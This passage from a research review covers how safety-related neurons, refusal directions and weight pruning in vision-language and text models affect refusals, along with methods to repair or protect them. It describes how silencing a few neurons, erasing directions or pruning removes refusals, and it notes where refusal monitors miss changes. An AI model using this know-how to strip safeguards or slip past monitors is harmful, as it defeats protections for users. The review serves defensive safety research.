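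Self-repair makes a unit look less important than it is. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

self-repair = change in the final score − change in the unit's own contribution

Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but the score drops by only 0.2 when the head is disabled. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and a removal test measures less than half of the head's contribution. If repair were complete, the test would detect no contribution. Rushing and Nanda found that repair was usually partial and varied widely from word to word. Some of it, possibly 30%, occurs because the model scales its activations to a standard size before the final step, so removing one contribution makes the others grow.

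The other units may not be reacting at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gradually removed the signal from one or two neurons that carry about half of a true-or-false judgement in four text-only models. They found that the contribution E of most other units they tested followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal is intact, 0 when it is gone and −1 when it is reversed. With illustrative values of own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, a unit contributes −1 to the correct answer in the intact model and +0.5 once the signal is gone. The unit opposes the signal in the intact model, and removing the signal leaves only the unit's own contribution, which can look like a backup switching on. Of 81 units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

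Neither account has been tested on refusal, but both affect how to interpret the repeated searches. In Qwen2.5-VL, the three rounds confirmed 76, 22 and 7 neurons, and across the ten models the first round found between 38% and 78% of the total. Li and colleagues describe the neurons found in later rounds as dormant backups. Some may instead be counterweights of the kind Ahmad and colleagues describe. Others may not have been tested earlier, because each round tested at most 500 of the roughly 2,000 candidates. Running the second round without silencing the neurons found in the first would show how many are backups.

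### Text neurons and picture neurons

The search with text requests found 48 to 130 neurons per model, averaging 88, or less than 0.01% of the total. The table shows refusal rates in percent before and after Li and colleagues held these text neurons at their average values on harmless inputs. The figures for harmful requests are averages over all eight image conditions, and harmful pictures came with the neutral question.

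| Model | Text neurons | Harmful requests refused | Harmful pictures refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 84.8 → 12.8 | 62.1 → 37.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 93.0 → 6.0 | 56.3 → 30.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 98.3 → 87.2 | 89.2 → 74.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 97.0 → 70.0 | 88.7 → 63.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 98.3 → 90.3 | 93.4 → 60.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 97.9 → 57.9 | 50.8 → 41.6 |
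| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 88.3 → 45.2 | 57.8 → 44.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 89.3 → 40.4 | 55.4 → 31.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 98.4 → 71.7 | 89.1 → 62.7 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 72.5 → 7.5 | 10.4 → 10.6 |

On average, refusals of harmful requests fell by 43 points. The drop was at least 40 points in six models, which suggests that much of their text refusal depends on a tiny set of neurons. The other four models still refused at least 70% of the requests. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, moved by at most 0.3 points in the seven models with results.

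Some of the neurons affect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. On the text-only requests in ViSafe-Eval, a judge model that read the answers found a drop in Qwen3.5-9B's refusals only 9% as large as the drop software found by counting stock phrases. The model was mostly still declining, but without the stock phrases. The search favours such neurons because it measures the probability that an answer starts with a standard refusal.

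The same search with harmful pictures confirmed only 0 to 9 neurons per model, 40 in total. Silencing them lowered refusals for held-out pictures from the same collection by 2.8 to 40 points, but raised refusals for the pictures in ViSafe-Eval in six of the eight models that had any. Li and colleagues suspect that the neurons respond to surface features of the first collection. The search confirmed no neurons in GLM-4.1V or Gemma. For GLM-4.1V, this is weak evidence that it has none, since the model refused only 5.7% of the pictures used in the search. The result is more striking for Gemma, which refused over 90% of them.

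Silencing the text neurons also lowered refusals of harmful pictures, by 20 points on average, so these counts don't show that a separate system produces those refusals. In Qwen3.5-9B, refusals fell by 33 points for pictures and only 8 for written requests. The name "text neurons" therefore reflects how the researchers found them more than what they do. The search tests neurons one at a time, so it can miss neurons that each have a small effect on refusals of pictures but a large effect together.

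### Counting directions

Safety information may also be spread over combinations of neurons. A layer's activations are a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one axis per number. A direction is a fixed combination of those numbers. The dimension of a subspace is the number of independent directions needed to span it.

Suppose a layer computes only three numbers, and every harmless prompt gives (0, 0, 0). If every harmful text request gives (4, 0, 0), harmfulness lies along one direction, and setting the first number to zero makes harmful and harmless requests identical. Now suppose that pictures of weapons give (4, 0, 0), pictures of drugs (0, 4, 0) and pictures of violence (0, 0, 4). Setting the first number to zero now makes only the weapon pictures identical to harmless prompts. The harmful pictures span a three-dimensional subspace, so making them all identical to harmless prompts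 requires setting all three numbers to zero.

Li and colleagues found the directions in a backbone layer that best separate harmful from harmless prompts, then erased the top k. Arditi and colleagues had used the same operation to erase a single refusal direction. The table shows the change in Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate, in percentage points, next to the change from erasing k random directions.

| Directions erased | Text | Text, random | Pictures | Pictures, random |
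|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

From results like these, they conclude that text safety lies in about 5 directions and visual safety in at least 50. Erasing more than about five directions has little further effect on text refusals, but some refusals remain. Erasing five lowered refusals by 5 points in Qwen2.5-VL, by 2 to 7 points in the three Qwen3-VL models, and by 48 points in GLM-4.1V. One likely reason for the small effects is that they erased the directions at only one layer, so later layers could rebuild the signal. Arditi and colleagues erased one direction at every layer and had a much larger effect on text-only models.

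The evidence for the figure of 50 is weaker. A single direction already accounts for 30 of the 53 points in the picture column. After subtracting the effect of random directions, the drop is almost the same for one direction (25 points), fifty (28) and a hundred (27). Qwen3-VL-2B fits the claim better, because its drop grew from 7 points with five directions to 42 with fifty. But only Qwen2.5-VL has a random comparison, so part of that growth may come from general damage to the model. Harmful pictures probably occupy more dimensions than harmful text in some of these models, but the experiment doesn't establish how many.

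### Studies that find shared neurons

Two other papers from 2026 report large sets of neurons that respond to harm in more than one kind of input. *SafeNexus* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that accept text, images and audio. For each kind of input, it ranked the neurons in every layer by how strongly they contribute to the layer's output on harmful prompts, listed the top 3%, and removed from the list those that also ranked high on harmless prompts. It calls the neurons on all three lists "universal" safety neurons.

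Silencing the universal neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B raised the ASR on Lingua-SafetyBench, a set of harmful image-and-text requests, from 29.7% to 52.1%. Silencing the same number of random neurons raised it only to 30.7%. Silencing every neuron on the image list raised it to 59.1%, so the universal neurons accounted for about three quarters of that increase. In VITA-1.5, they accounted for nearly all of the increase.

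*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied almost the same selection rule to Qwen3-VL-8B in ten languages. Within each language, 70% to 80% of the neurons selected for requests with the danger mainly in the image were also selected for requests with the danger mainly in the text. Silencing the selected neurons raised the attack success rate from 30.7% to 51.2% for image risks and from 19.6% to 58.4% for text risks. The papers share three authors and a method, so neither is fully independent confirmation of the other.

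This need not contradict the finding of many text neurons and almost no picture neurons, because the studies measure different things. Li and colleagues counted a neuron only if it changed refusals by itself. Yu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues selected neurons that were strongly active, then silenced the whole set. A large set can matter even if few of its neurons would pass a test individually. All three groups found that some of the same neurons support refusals of both written and pictured harm.

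The high overlap may still overstate how many safety-specific neurons the two lists share. Even when the danger is mainly in the image, the prompt includes a written question. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions as the harmless comparison for both lists, so neurons that respond to any open-ended request could appear on both.

The transfer result is weaker evidence of sharing between text and image risks. Fine-tuning neurons found with text risks reduced the ASR for image risks by 45% on average, and fine-tuning neurons found with image risks reduced the ASR for text risks by 60%. But fine-tuning random neurons lowered the ASR for image risks from 30.7% to 7.7%, almost as far as the 6.2% reached with the selected neurons. Training can evidently add refusals in many places, so a lower ASR after training is little evidence of where the original refusals came from.

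Li and colleagues' study and Shi and colleagues' study both include Qwen3-VL-8B, so comparing the two neuron lists for that model would be the most direct way to settle their remaining disagreement. No one appears to have published such a comparison, and Li and colleagues withhold their lists because attackers could use them.

### How deep in the backbone

The text neurons cluster in the middle layers, in the feed-forward part that processes each token separately. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, found something similar in text-only models by copying weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They tested a pair of 28-layer models on 100 harmful requests that only the safety-trained model refused. Copying all the feed-forward weights restored 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights restored 8. Copying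 the feed-forward weights also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts.

They then copied the feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, each time adding the block that helped most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which covered two pairs of models and three sets of requests, but their lead was small. Alone, that block restored 13 of the 100 refusals, and the next best restored 11. In the second pair, no single block restored more than 2 of 30. Six blocks together restored 64 of the 100 refusals and all seven restored 61, so the blocks interact and their effects aren't additive. The evidence for feed-forward weights is much stronger than the evidence for any particular depth.

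*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured which layers of VLMs show a refusal signal. At each backbone layer, it converted the activation at the prompt's last token into scores for words, then compared these with a set of refusal-related words such as "sorry" and "illegal". In a version of LLaVA-1.6, layers 16 to 29 best separated unsafe prompts from safe ones. Increasing the weights of those layers by 10% raised refusals from 33 to 47 in a test of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts, so the layers influence refusal.

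The signal was weaker and peaked later for jailbreak prompts than for direct requests, and it peaked later still when the jailbreak included a generated image. Jiang and colleagues conclude that visual input delays the safety signal. The delay seems to depend on the question too, because direct harmful requests with a matching image still produced a strong signal. If the question only mentions "this activity", the backbone has to identify what the picture shows before it can detect the danger, which would explain a later peak.

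The findings about layers 8 to 11 and layers 16 to 29 need not conflict, even if we ignore the differences between the models. Weights in one layer can start a computation that becomes recognizable as "sorry" many layers later. Converting activations into words also works best near the output, so it could miss an earlier signal in another form.

Zhang and colleagues measured the signal along the refusal direction at the last input token, before the model writes anything, with and without a blank image. In three of five models, the image shifted this signal the same way it shifted the refusal rate. In Kimi-VL and the Mixed version of LLaVA-1.5, it changed the refusal rate but not the signal. A monitor that tracks only this signal would miss the change in those two models.

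### Predictions for altered models

These results suggest which structural changes should weaken which refusals. Few of the predictions have been tested.

| Change | Expected effect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the text neurons | Fewer refusals of harmful requests, and of harmful pictures | Confirmed in most of the ten models, with very different sizes of effect |
| Losing as many random neurons | Little change | Confirmed in Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-Omni and VITA-1.5 |
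| Losing middle layers of the backbone | Fewer refusals of both | Not tested in VLMs |
| Losing late layers of the backbone | A larger loss for indirect requests that depend on a picture | Not tested |
| Exiting the image encoder early | No change without an image, fewer refusals of harmful pictures | Tested only with harmless pictures and harmful requests |

Text refusal should be most vulnerable to pruning that keeps only what ordinary tasks need. Silencing the text neurons barely affected MMLU, so a pruning method guided by such tasks would do little to protect them. Restoring particular weights after pruning might help. Random damage of the same size should do much less harm. If training with some of the text neurons switched off spread refusal over more of the network, the model might tolerate both kinds of damage better.

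Refusals of harmful pictures have an extra weakness, because information about the danger has to pass through the encoder and the projector first. An early exit should reduce these refusals most when the encoder no longer conveys what makes the picture dangerous. If the picture is of a written request, the model can then no longer read the request, so it can't carry it out either. The worrying cases would be exits where the model no longer refuses but still understands enough to give useful instructions. Testing for these cases requires harmful pictures paired with a neutral question, and an accuracy test on the same pictures.

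If Bachu and colleagues are right that unfamiliar vectors cause the lost refusals, the text neurons should respond less to the same harmful request when the encoder exits early. Li and colleagues studied only the backbone and did not vary the encoder layer, so this remains untested. If the neurons respond as strongly as before and the model still complies, the cause must be elsewhere in the backbone.

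## Pruned models and the restoration of safety-critical weights

To preserve a model's performance on ordinary tasks, most pruning methods run the model on a small sample of ordinary requests, score each weight by how much it contributes to the answers, and set the lowest-scoring weights to zero. If the sample contains no refusals, a weight that matters mainly for refusing gets a low score. Pruning can then weaken refusals while leaving the model's other abilities largely intact.

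### Wanda on a small matrix

The pruning method Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the input it acts on:

score = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖xⱼ‖

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects input j to output i. The size of input j, ‖xⱼ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared values over the tokens in the sample. As Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, removing the weights with the lowest scores roughly minimizes the change in each layer's output. This holds only for inputs like those in the sample.

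Suppose a layer has four inputs and two outputs, A and B. Input 3 is almost inactive during ordinary answers but active during refusals. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size during ordinary answers | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Size during refusals | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Weights for output A | 0.5 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Wanda scores for output A | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
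| Weights for output B | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Wanda scores for output B | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The Wanda scores use the input sizes measured during ordinary answers. Pruning to 50% sparsity sets half the weights to zero, in this case the two with the lowest scores in each row. Output A loses the weights 1.5 and 0.3, and output B loses −0.1 and 0.9. This removes both weights on input 3, even though one of them, 1.5, was the largest in the matrix.

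An ordinary token with inputs (2, 1, 0, 0) gives A = 0.4 before and after pruning. A token in a refusal with inputs (1, 1, 3, 0) gives A = 4.4 before and −0.1 after. If later layers depend on a high value of A to refuse, pruning removes that high value. Pruning by scores based on refusals would have kept both removed weights, which would have scored 1.5 × 6 = 9.0 and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

### Six VLMs at half their weights

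Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, used Wanda to remove half the weights in the backbones of six VLMs with 7 to 11 billion parameters. They scored the weights using 100 to 128 examples per model, all with harmless pictures and instructions. They tested the pruned models on 500 harmful prompts from SafeBench and 468 from Ch³Ef, with Llama Guard 3 Vision as the judge.

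The table gives the average ASR on the two sets and the average score on two ordinary benchmarks, MMBench and DocVQA. "Repaired" refers to the restoration method described below. All figures are percentages.

| Model | ASR, original | ASR, pruned | ASR, repaired | Lost safety recovered | Ordinary score, original → pruned → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.88 | 14.47 | 11.02 | 27.40 | 90.76 → 88.56 → 88.57 |
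| Qwen2-VL | 6.77 | 22.24 | 16.78 | 35.29 | 85.92 → 76.10 → 77.31 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.69 | 17.60 | 14.57 | 104.12 | 70.21 → 65.17 → 64.85 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.30 | 18.12 | 17.09 | 36.52 | 71.06 → 64.98 → 64.65 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.85 | 17.71 | 16.99 | 14.81 | 75.92 → 70.66 → 70.47 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.69 | 8.98 | 7.93 | 16.69 | 76.44 → 67.39 → 65.45 |

Qwen2.5-VL's results fit the explanation best. Pruning lowered its scores on ordinary tasks by about 2 points but raised its attack success rate (ASR) almost eightfold. When someone asked the pruned model how to set up a fake investment scheme, its response included a note that fraud is illegal, followed by the steps. The contrast was even clearer in a text-only test by the same researchers. Removing half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights left its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions unchanged at 82.17%, but its harmful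 answers to 100 AdvBench requests rose from 4 to 23.

The three LLaVA-NeXT models show no such split. Pruning lowered their scores on ordinary tasks by 5 to 6 points and raised their ASRs by 3 to 5 points. Their ASRs were already high before pruning, so the models had few refusals to lose.

An attack success rate (ASR) can also hide a loss of refusals when pruning damages a model's ability to write coherently. Elluru and colleagues pruned LLaVA-1.6-13B with Wanda and had a judge model sort its answers to 420 harmful inputs into genuine refusals, incoherent text and coherent harmful answers.

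| Version | Genuine refusals (%) | Incoherent (%) | Harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0 | 0.0 | 61.0 |
| 30% of weights removed | 31.7 | 3.8 | 64.4 |
| 50% of weights removed | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.1 |
| All weights stored in 4 bits | 33.9 | 1.9 | 64.2 |

At 50% sparsity the model refused little more than half as often as the original, and more than a fifth of its output was incoherent. It also gave fewer harmful answers, so it would look safer than the original if judged by ASR alone. The last row comes from quantization, which keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Quantization saves about three quarters of the memory and preserved far more refusals than removing half the weights did.

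### Three pruning scores, three levels of damage

The pruning method made a large difference in Qwen2.5-VL. Li and colleagues also pruned the model to 50% sparsity with SNIP and SparseGPT, using the same kind of harmless sample. The attack success rate (ASR) was 6.36% with SNIP and 3.10% with SparseGPT, compared with 14.47% with Wanda.

SNIP estimates how much the loss on the correct answer would change if a weight became zero:

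score = |Wᵢⱼ × ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ|

SNIP gives a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 a score of 0.01. Unlike Wanda's score, SNIP's depends on how the rest of the network uses a layer's output.

SparseGPT looks at one layer at a time, as Wanda does, but also considers how the inputs overlap:

score = Wᵢⱼ² / [(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

X is the table of the layer's inputs, with one row per token, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If the inputs were uncorrelated and λ were zero, the score would equal the square of Wanda's, and the two methods would rank the weights identically. When other inputs carry nearly the same information as input j, the denominator grows and the score drops. The original SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes.

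General damage from pruning can't explain the differences in attack success rate, because the SparseGPT model was the safest of the three but scored lowest on ordinary tasks, at 87.26% compared with 88.56% for Wanda and 88.74% for SNIP. Chance can't explain them either, since on SafeBench the Wanda model gave 56 harmful answers and the SparseGPT model gave 15.

SparseGPT may preserve refusals better than Wanda because the signals behind them are weak in ordinary data but don't duplicate any other input. SparseGPT would tend to keep the weights for such inputs, whereas Wanda would discard them. SparseGPT's adjustment of the remaining weights may also help. Li and colleagues tested neither explanation, and they compared the three methods on only one VLM, so the ranking could differ in others. For Qwen2.5-VL, though, choosing SparseGPT improved safety more than repairing the Wanda version, which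 still had an ASR of 11.02% after the repair.

### Choosing which weights to put back

The repair, Hierarchical Safety Realignment (HSR), restores a few of the removed weights to their original values. It first ranks the backbone's attention heads. Each head has query, key and value matrices, the weights that control what it attends to and passes on. Li and colleagues switch off one head at a time by multiplying one of these matrices by a number close to zero. They run the model on harmful requests with and without the head, and find the main directions along which the activations vary in each case. The head's score is the sum of the angles between the two sets of directions, so a head that changes nothing scores zero.

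This score measures any change in how the model processes harmful requests, so a head that helps the model read the request could score as highly as one that helps it refuse.

Within the highest-ranked heads, the researchers score every weight twice with the same formula that guided the pruning. The utility score comes from harmless examples. The safety score comes from harmful pictures and instructions paired with proper refusals, counting only the activations during the refusal. HSR then restores

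(top q% by safety ∩ top p_max% by utility) − top p% by utility

The last term covers the weights that remain after pruning, so p is 50 at 50% sparsity. The limit p_max is higher than p and excludes weights that contribute almost nothing to ordinary answers.

In the example matrix, q = 25 selects the two weights with the highest safety scores, 1.5 and 0.9. A p_max of 75 admits the six weights with the highest utility scores, which include both, so both return. If p_max admitted only five weights, 1.5 would return and 0.9 would not. Restoring 1.5 alone brings output A back to 4.4 for the refusal token. (Li and colleagues call the restored units neurons, but their formulas select individual weights.)

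For Qwen2.5-VL under Wanda, HSR restored about two of every million weights that pruning had removed, or roughly 6,000 weights. The share of lost safety it recovered was

(14.47 − 11.02) / (14.47 − 1.88) = 3.45 / 12.59 = 27.4%

That is a large effect for so few weights, but almost three quarters of the damage remains. The method also recovered about 21% of the lost safety in both Qwen models when pruning kept exactly two weights in every group of four, a pattern that some hardware can use to run faster.

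### Why most of the damage remains

HSR restores weights only in attention heads. In text-only models, Zong and colleagues found that feed-forward weights restored far more refusals than attention weights, and the safety neurons identified in VLMs also cluster in the feed-forward layers. HSR therefore probably can't recover most of what pruning removed.

Li and colleagues also restored every removed weight in the selected heads, which for Qwen2.5-VL meant 650 times as many weights as in the selective repair. The ASR on SafeBench was 9.4%, compared with 9.0% for the selective repair and 11.2% with no repair. If restoring the complete heads doesn't undo the damage, much of it must lie outside them. Because the full repair did slightly worse than the selective one, the researchers conclude that some weights actively harm safety, but the difference is only two answers.

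The weights that HSR restores also aren't specific to safety. After Wanda removed 60% of Qwen2-VL's weights, HSR mainly repaired general ability, raising the model's score on ordinary tasks from 48.17% to 63.37% but lowering its attack success rate only from 27.05% to 25.61%.

Elluru and colleagues question whether there is a compact set of parts to protect. They divided LLaVA-1.6-13B into 81 parts, the projector plus the attention and feed-forward steps of each backbone layer, and identified the 30 that most influenced refusal. Removing half the weights in those 30 left genuine refusals at 32.5%, compared with an average of 32.6% when they did the same to 30 random parts. Pruning the other 51 parts instead reduced refusals to 27.7%. The drop per pruned part was about 0.22 percentage points for both the selected 30 and the other 51.

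However, these parts are very large. A feed-forward step contains thousands of neurons, and Wanda may have kept the few that matter for refusal or removed them in both conditions. The result is good evidence against protecting whole layers based on such a ranking, but much weaker evidence about individual neurons or weights.

### Llama 3 and the recovery above 100%

Recovery was weakest in the two models built on Llama 3. Going by the percentages, pruning added 46 harmful answers in LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3, and HSR removed 7 of them. In Llama 3.2 Vision, HSR removed 10 of the 61 that pruning added and lowered the score on ordinary tasks by almost 2 points. Li and colleagues don't explain why recovery was weakest in these models. The layout of the attention heads can't be the whole reason, because LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral has the same numbers of layers, heads and key-value groups as LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3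 but had the highest recovery of all the models.

That recovery of 104.12% would mean that the repaired model was safer than the original. The excess over 100% comes from about three answers, with one more harmful answer than the original on SafeBench and two fewer on Ch³Ef. The larger problem is that pruning raised this model's ASR by only 2.91 points. That increase is the denominator of the recovery ratio, so a small change in the repaired model's ASR changes the ratio a lot. If the tests before and after pruning had used separate samples of prompts, chance alone could have produced a difference of about 3 points. They used the same prompts, which probably reduces the uncertainty, but 2.91 points is still a poor basis for a percentage.

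The repaired model's ASR also depends on the settings. With q at 35, it was 14.57%, the figure in the table. With q at 50, it was 16.03%, a recovery of 54%. Keeping q at 50 but repairing eight heads instead of four gave an ASR of 16.55%, a recovery of 36%. Li and colleagues describe no separate set of prompts for choosing these settings, so the reported figure may partly reflect choosing the settings that did best on the test itself.

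The Qwen results are more reliable because pruning damaged those models more. HSR removed 33 of the 121 harmful answers that pruning added in Qwen2.5-VL, and 53 of 150 in Qwen2-VL. But even for Qwen2.5-VL, the reported 34% recovery under SparseGPT amounts to four answers.

HSR needs the original weights and someone willing to run the repair. A developer who prunes its own model has both, but someone who prunes a downloaded copy may not bother. This is a reason to train models in advance to refuse even without their safety-critical units, as *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) and *Mask2Shield* (2026) do with text-only models.

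### Protecting refusals during pruning

In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) try to prevent the damage in text-only models. Their method, Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning (AAPP), builds on Probe Pruning, which chooses what to leave out for each batch of prompts. Probe Pruning first sends a few tokens through the next few layers and uses their activations to estimate which channels the batch needs. A channel is one input to a layer and all the weights that act on it, like a column in the example matrix.

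This makes the sample problem less severe, since the scores depend partly on the current prompts. But a channel needed for a refusal may still rank too low to survive. AAPP therefore compares the batch's pattern of channel activity, p, with typical patterns for harmful prompts, h, and harmless prompts, s. It treats the batch as harmful if

KL(p ‖ s) − KL(p ‖ h) ≥ τ

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and τ is a chosen threshold. (The paper's formula has the two terms the other way round, which would protect refusals on harmless prompts, but its description of the method matches this version.) With two channels, take p = (0.6, 0.4), h = (0.7, 0.3) and s = (0.2, 0.8). The divergence from the harmless pattern is 0.38 and from the harmful one 0.02, so the difference is 0.36.

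For a harmful batch, AAPP always keeps a set of channels that are usually the most active on harmful prompts. If a layer has 1,000 channels and the method prunes 30%, it keeps 700. At Patel and colleagues' setting, 300 of those are the reserved channels and the other 400 are the highest-scoring of the rest. For a harmless batch, AAPP keeps the 700 highest-scoring channels.

In the model that gained most from AAPP, the refusal rate at 30% pruning was 0.57 with AAPP, 0.38 with ordinary Probe Pruning and 0.32 with random pruning. Models pruned with AAPP still lost many refusals. If the unpruned model's behaviour is taken as correct, Llama-2-7B-chat wrongly accepted requests 31.3% of the time with Probe Pruning and 25.4% with AAPP. Qwen2.5-14B did so 16.9% of the time with Probe Pruning and 9.2% with AAPP.

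The protection depends on recognizing the harmful batch in time. A channel that is active on harmful prompts may also represent the dangerous subject instead of the refusal. In a VLM, an attached picture could change the activity pattern enough to make a comparison based on text inaccurate, but Patel and colleagues did not test a VLM.

### Pruning that makes a model safer

Removing weights doesn't always weaken safety. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, used a modified Wanda score to find weights that are more active when a model gives harmful answers than when it gives safe ones:

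score = (Wanda score on unsafe answers) / (Wanda score on safe answers)

Llama Guard 4 sorted the model's own answers into two kinds, and only activations during the answer counted. The size of the weight appears in both scores and almost cancels out in their ratio, so the ratio mainly compares how active an input is in the two kinds of answer.

At each step, the method removes 10% of the weights in one matrix and calculates the scores again. It stops once about 3% of all the weights are gone. A simple version always prunes the matrix with the highest score, while a slower version tries several sequences and keeps the best. These are the results of the slower version:

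| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Usefulness score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (text only) | 22.8 → 1.17 | 22.7 → 46.0 | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 17.1 → 1.96 | 17.0 → 26.3 | 7.88 → 6.45 |

The pruned Mistral refused almost half of a set of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, so part of the gain comes from refusing more requests in general. LLaVA's refusals rose less, but its answers became less useful. The weights had to be removed gradually. When Si and colleagues removed 3% of Mistral's weights in a single pass, 11.2% of its answers were still unsafe and its usefulness score fell sharply to 2.70.

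The unsafe rates are probably too low as well. Si and colleagues count an answer as unsafe only if Llama Guard flags it and it contains no phrase from a list of refusals, which includes the single words "illegal" and "unethical". Under this rule, the pruned Qwen2.5-VL's instructions for a fake investment scheme would have counted as safe because they came with a warning that fraud is illegal. They applied the same rule before and after pruning, so a large improvement is still likely, but some of it could come from added warnings.

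These results are compatible with the damage that Li and colleagues measured, because ordinary pruning removes whatever harmless tasks don't need without accounting for its effect on refusals, while Si and colleagues deliberately remove the weights that harmful answers use more than safe ones. The LLaVA result is also useful evidence for VLMs. The researchers found the weights using text alone and left the image encoder unchanged, yet the model gave fewer unsafe answers to requests with pictures.

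### Removing whole layers of the backbone

Researchers already remove whole backbone layers from vision-language models (VLMs) to save computation, but no published test seems to measure the models' refusals afterward. In *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models through Domain-Aware Layer Selection*, Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026) removed 10%, 25% and 40% of the removable layers in two sizes of Qwen3-VL. They then tested the models on mathematics, charts, science questions and visual perception, but not refusals. Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Skip-It?*, also judged layer skipping by task performance. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests refusals, but it scales and steers the activations of image-encoder layers rather than removing backbone layers.

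Khaki and colleagues' method of choosing layers could weaken refusals for the same reason Wanda could. They compare the vectors entering and leaving each layer, and treat a layer as redundant if it barely changes them on mathematical or general visual tasks. That layer could still be important for refusing harmful requests.

The text-only evidence goes back to *Causality Analysis for Evaluating the Security of Large Language Models* (2023), in which Zhao, Li and Sun skipped one layer at a time by copying the previous layer's output forward. In Llama-2-13B, skipping early layer 3 (the paper's numbering) had by far the largest effect on responses to harmful prompts. The model still refused, but the reported probability of the start of the refusal fell from 0.998 to 0.374. The refusal also began with "Sorry" instead of "I cannot", so some of the lost probability may have gone to other ways of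 refusing.

Skipping the same layer made the model refuse a question about the largest planet, saying that it could not give harmful answers. This suggests that the layer helps to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and that the refusals come from elsewhere in the model. In Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-13B, the most influential layer was even earlier, and skipping it reduced the output to strings of zeros or ones. Vicuna-13B is the backbone of the larger LLaVA-1.5, so skipping that layer would probably break the VLM too.

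Removing more layers makes the results harder to interpret. *SoK* (2025), a survey of causal methods for studying language-model security, notes that researchers usually restrict such tests to consecutive layers to keep the output coherent. Li and Harris included ShortGPT, which deletes layers, and LaCo, which merges them. Both reduce Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 32 layers to 24.

| Measure (%) | All 32 layers | ShortGPT | LaCo |
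|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, HarmBench | 3.77 | 70.44 | 20.75 |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 4.40 | 76.80 | 46.40 |
| Answers stuck in a loop, WildJailbreak | 0.00 | 97.92 | 88.54 |
| School maths problems solved | 70.36 | 2.05 | 2.58 |

The models pruned with ShortGPT and LaCo gave more unsafe answers, but they also lost most of their other abilities and refused far more harmless requests. A judge that has to label repetitive text as safe or unsafe may also do so inconsistently. These results therefore provide little evidence that removing whole layers damages refusals before other abilities. Refusals did weaken before maths ability when Azizi and colleagues ran Ouro-1.4B-Thinking for fewer loops, but that change repeats the same block of weights fewer times without deleting any layers.

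The effect of removing layers also depends on which ones remain. In models that skip layers token by token, Li and Harris restored one skipped layer at a time and found that some layers lowered the rate of unsafe answers while others raised it. Restoring computation while the model read the prompt helped more consistently than doing so while it wrote the answer.

The shortened Qwen3-VL models would make a good test because Khaki and colleagues fine-tune them on 200,000 ordinary examples after removing layers, which should restore coherent output. Researchers would need to measure the models' refusals before and after fine-tuning, since training on ordinary tasks could weaken refusals that survived the removal.

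## Training a model to refuse while safety-related units are switched off

A developer could train a model before release to keep refusing even after it loses the units that normally produce its refusals, rather than repair it after pruning. The clearest test of this idea is *Mask2Shield*, a July 2026 paper that introduced a training method of the same name. The paper covers ten model configurations with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all of them language models without vision.

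The goal is for the model to keep refusing after it loses any one of the parts that support refusal. Coalson and Hong (2026) note in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that four chat models answered harmful requests after just one direction in their activations was erased, even though refusal usually involves several directions. They call such refusals "fail-open", because a partial failure leads to compliance, and argue that developers should make them "fail-closed".

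### The mask and the teacher

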